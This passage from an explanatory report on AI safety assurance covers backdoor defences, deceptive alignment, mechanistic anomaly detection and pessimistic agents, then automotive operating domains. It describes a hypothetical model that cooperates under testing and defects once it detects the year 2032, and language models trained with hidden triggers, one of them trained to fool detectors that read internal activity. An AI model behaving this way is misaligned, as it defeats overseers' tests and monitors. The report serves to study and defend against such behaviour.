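The defender can use the suspect classifier to label a small random sample, learn a new classifier from the sample and compare the two on the suspect input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs probably contains none whose labels the attacker changed, so the new classifier tends to give the label that the original would have given without the attacker's changes. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. For a class of VC dimension d, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most about 15dε. With d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000, the bound is 0.15%. With d = 10,000 and the same ε,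 it exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee.

The general version of this defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that fast defences exist for any class that is easy to learn. But for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, again under cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence can do noticeably better than guessing. Their positive results also require the trigger to be chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make it impossible to tell which of the two classifiers was the original.

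### A model that recognises tests

In the second thought experiment, a model learns during training, without anyone planting the behavior, to cooperate when it sees signs of being trained or tested and to act differently when those signs are absent. Christiano and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

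Before 2032, this model passes every test, and running more tests only produces a smaller, equally misleading bound. From 2032 on, every input may contain evidence of the date. A detector that ignores the date would flag none of these inputs, while one that reacts to it would flag them all, and engineers might reasonably conclude that the inputs had drifted harmlessly and recalibrate the detector.

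Drawing the test inputs at random from real use would help. If the model cannot tell which of its actions people will check, the checked actions are a fair sample of all of them, and the usual bounds apply to the period sampled. But people would check most of these actions after the model had taken them, so random checks can limit how long bad behaviour continues but cannot prevent the first instance from causing a catastrophe.

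Newly trained classifiers are not a convincing defence here. Christiano and colleagues note that a similar learning process produced the deception, and that the occasion on which the model stops cooperating is not random. They are more hopeful about methods that examine how a model arrives at its output.

### Detecting unusual causes

Christiano and colleagues give a simple example of such a method for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until they reach an answer. Few random inputs follow a very long path through the tree, so an attacker who wants to change the answer on only a few inputs needs a long path. The defender flags any input whose path is too long, and this check takes no longer than running the tree once.

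ARC proposes a similar approach for neural networks, called mechanistic anomaly detection. It looks for outliers in how a model handles an input, rather than in the inputs themselves. In the diamond example, engineers would start with trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. They would find the mechanisms inside the model that account for its prediction in those cases. When the model later makes the same prediction, they would check whether the same mechanisms are responsible.

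ARC's proposed rule decides which predictions to flag based on the share of trusted cases that each mechanism explains. Suppose three mechanisms explain 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of these cases, and engineers are confident that bad mechanisms explain less than 1%. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 99% might then contain all the good ones. The first two form such a set, so the system flags a prediction that depends on the third. It accepts predictions that depend on the first or second, because no set missing either one reaches 99%.

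Detecting a change in the mechanism behind a model's answers could in principle catch a model that recognises tests. During training, its answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to be honest stays the same. If it later starts choosing answers strategically, a different mechanism produces them, even if the input looks ordinary. ARC adds that a flag may not be enough where a temporary shutdown would itself cause a catastrophe.

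The rule also flags good behaviour that is new. If no trusted case includes a robbery, the system may flag a clever defence against a robber just as it would flag tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, predicts such false alarms even when a robber merely brings a different kind of drill, though others at ARC expected them to be less common. The essay also argues that a power-seeking model might betray its users for the same reason it had cooperated earlier, to gain power. Its author thinks an even greater problem is that nobody knows what a working algorithm would look like.

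Experiments have used simpler substitutes for ARC's explanations. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and a detector identified the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detector was partly reacting to the name, so they used 16 names for each kind of behaviour, trained detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard questions with different names.

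The best detector that had seen only trusted examples reached an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was often almost perfect in arithmetic. On two of Llama's other tasks, the average detector performed close to chance, even though the model had learned the faulty behaviour. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but are not ready for high-stakes use.

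Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results on hidden triggers. Their method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how much better or worse the model does on each trusted example and on the new input. If the model handles two inputs similarly, its results on them should rise and fall together. A weak correlation between its results on the new input and on the trusted examples suggests that it is handling the new input by an unusual mechanism.

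On language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, the method had AUROCs of at least 0.98. One of these models had been trained to make its internal activity on triggered inputs resemble its normal activity. On that model, four detectors that read internal activity had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.91, while the method separated triggered from normal inputs perfectly. However, the training was designed to defeat detectors that read internal activity, so it was not an adaptive attack on the method.

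The method did worse on image classifiers when the trigger was in only 0.1% of the training data. Its best version for single inputs scored 0.63, compared with 0.93 when the trigger was in 5%, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5. These scores are somewhat optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result. The method also needs more computation than most detectors and a set of examples on which people trust the model's reasons as well as its answers. Such a set might not exist for a model that had been deceptive throughout training.

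### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agents keep several possible models of the world and judge each action by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible model predicts. Suppose a robot can take a short route or a long one. One model predicts a reward of 10 for the short route, another predicts a loss of 1,000, and both predict a reward of 6 for the long route. The pessimistic robot takes the long route even if it considers the second model unlikely, as long as that model is still sufficiently plausible.

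*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a pessimistic agent that avoids unfamiliar actions without a separate detector, because its models disagree most about things it has not experienced. The paper defines an event as a set of histories, each with the action that follows, so it can describe whether something has happened before without classifying it as good or bad.

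Pessimism protects such an agent only if at least one of its plausible models predicts the danger. If too many models predict harm, the agent may do nothing useful unless it can ask a person for help, as in the previous section. Comparing a large set of world models is also far beyond what a hospital could do with a neural network.

### Operating domains in automotive safety guidance

Vehicle engineers avoid making claims "for every Q" by declaring an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For a driving system, this might include certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. Patel and Jung describe two documents that apply to such systems. One, ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise even when no part is broken. It requires the remaining risk of the whole driving function to meet set criteria, from which engineers can derive limits for individual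 components. It also requires them to evaluate how the system responds to conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as rain.

ISO 21448 gives an example of a statistical argument, but the example assumes a single environment and does not cover what can be concluded about others. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, partly addresses this gap. If an AI component meets its safety requirements for only some inputs, its developers must identify that limitation and report it to the builders of the surrounding system.

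Patel and Jung's approach leads to a practical intermediate standard. Engineers divide the domain into conditions, such as clear weather and rain, and require the system to meet its error limit in each one, so good results in clear weather can't offset bad ones in rain. The system then meets the limit for any mix of these conditions, as long as the inputs within each condition resemble the test data. This standard is worst-case across conditions and average-case within them.

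More conditions require more testing. The minimum of 368 independent recordings for a 1% limit in section 6 applies to a single condition at a 2.5% risk of a false conclusion. If a safety argument depends on twenty conditions and the total risk has to stay at 2.5%, each condition needs at least 666 recordings, or 13,320 in total. Engineers can record rare conditions deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur, so this testing is more feasible than testing for unknown failures.

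When a system fails in one condition, its developers can set a stricter threshold for that condition or use one threshold that works in all conditions. The manufacturer can also exclude the condition from the domain, limit what the vehicle does in that condition, or add protection elsewhere, for example in motion planning. Patel and Jung recommend a second limit, on missed objects, which works like a minimum answer rate.

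In aviation research, the runway monitor in section 5 followed the same pattern and checked only the aircraft's position and attitude. Such a check is easier to validate than a general novelty detector because engineers know exactly what it should flag. Some boundaries are harder to measure. A car that uses a different threshold in rain has to detect rain, and Patel and Jung point out that detection errors count towards the system's permitted error rate.
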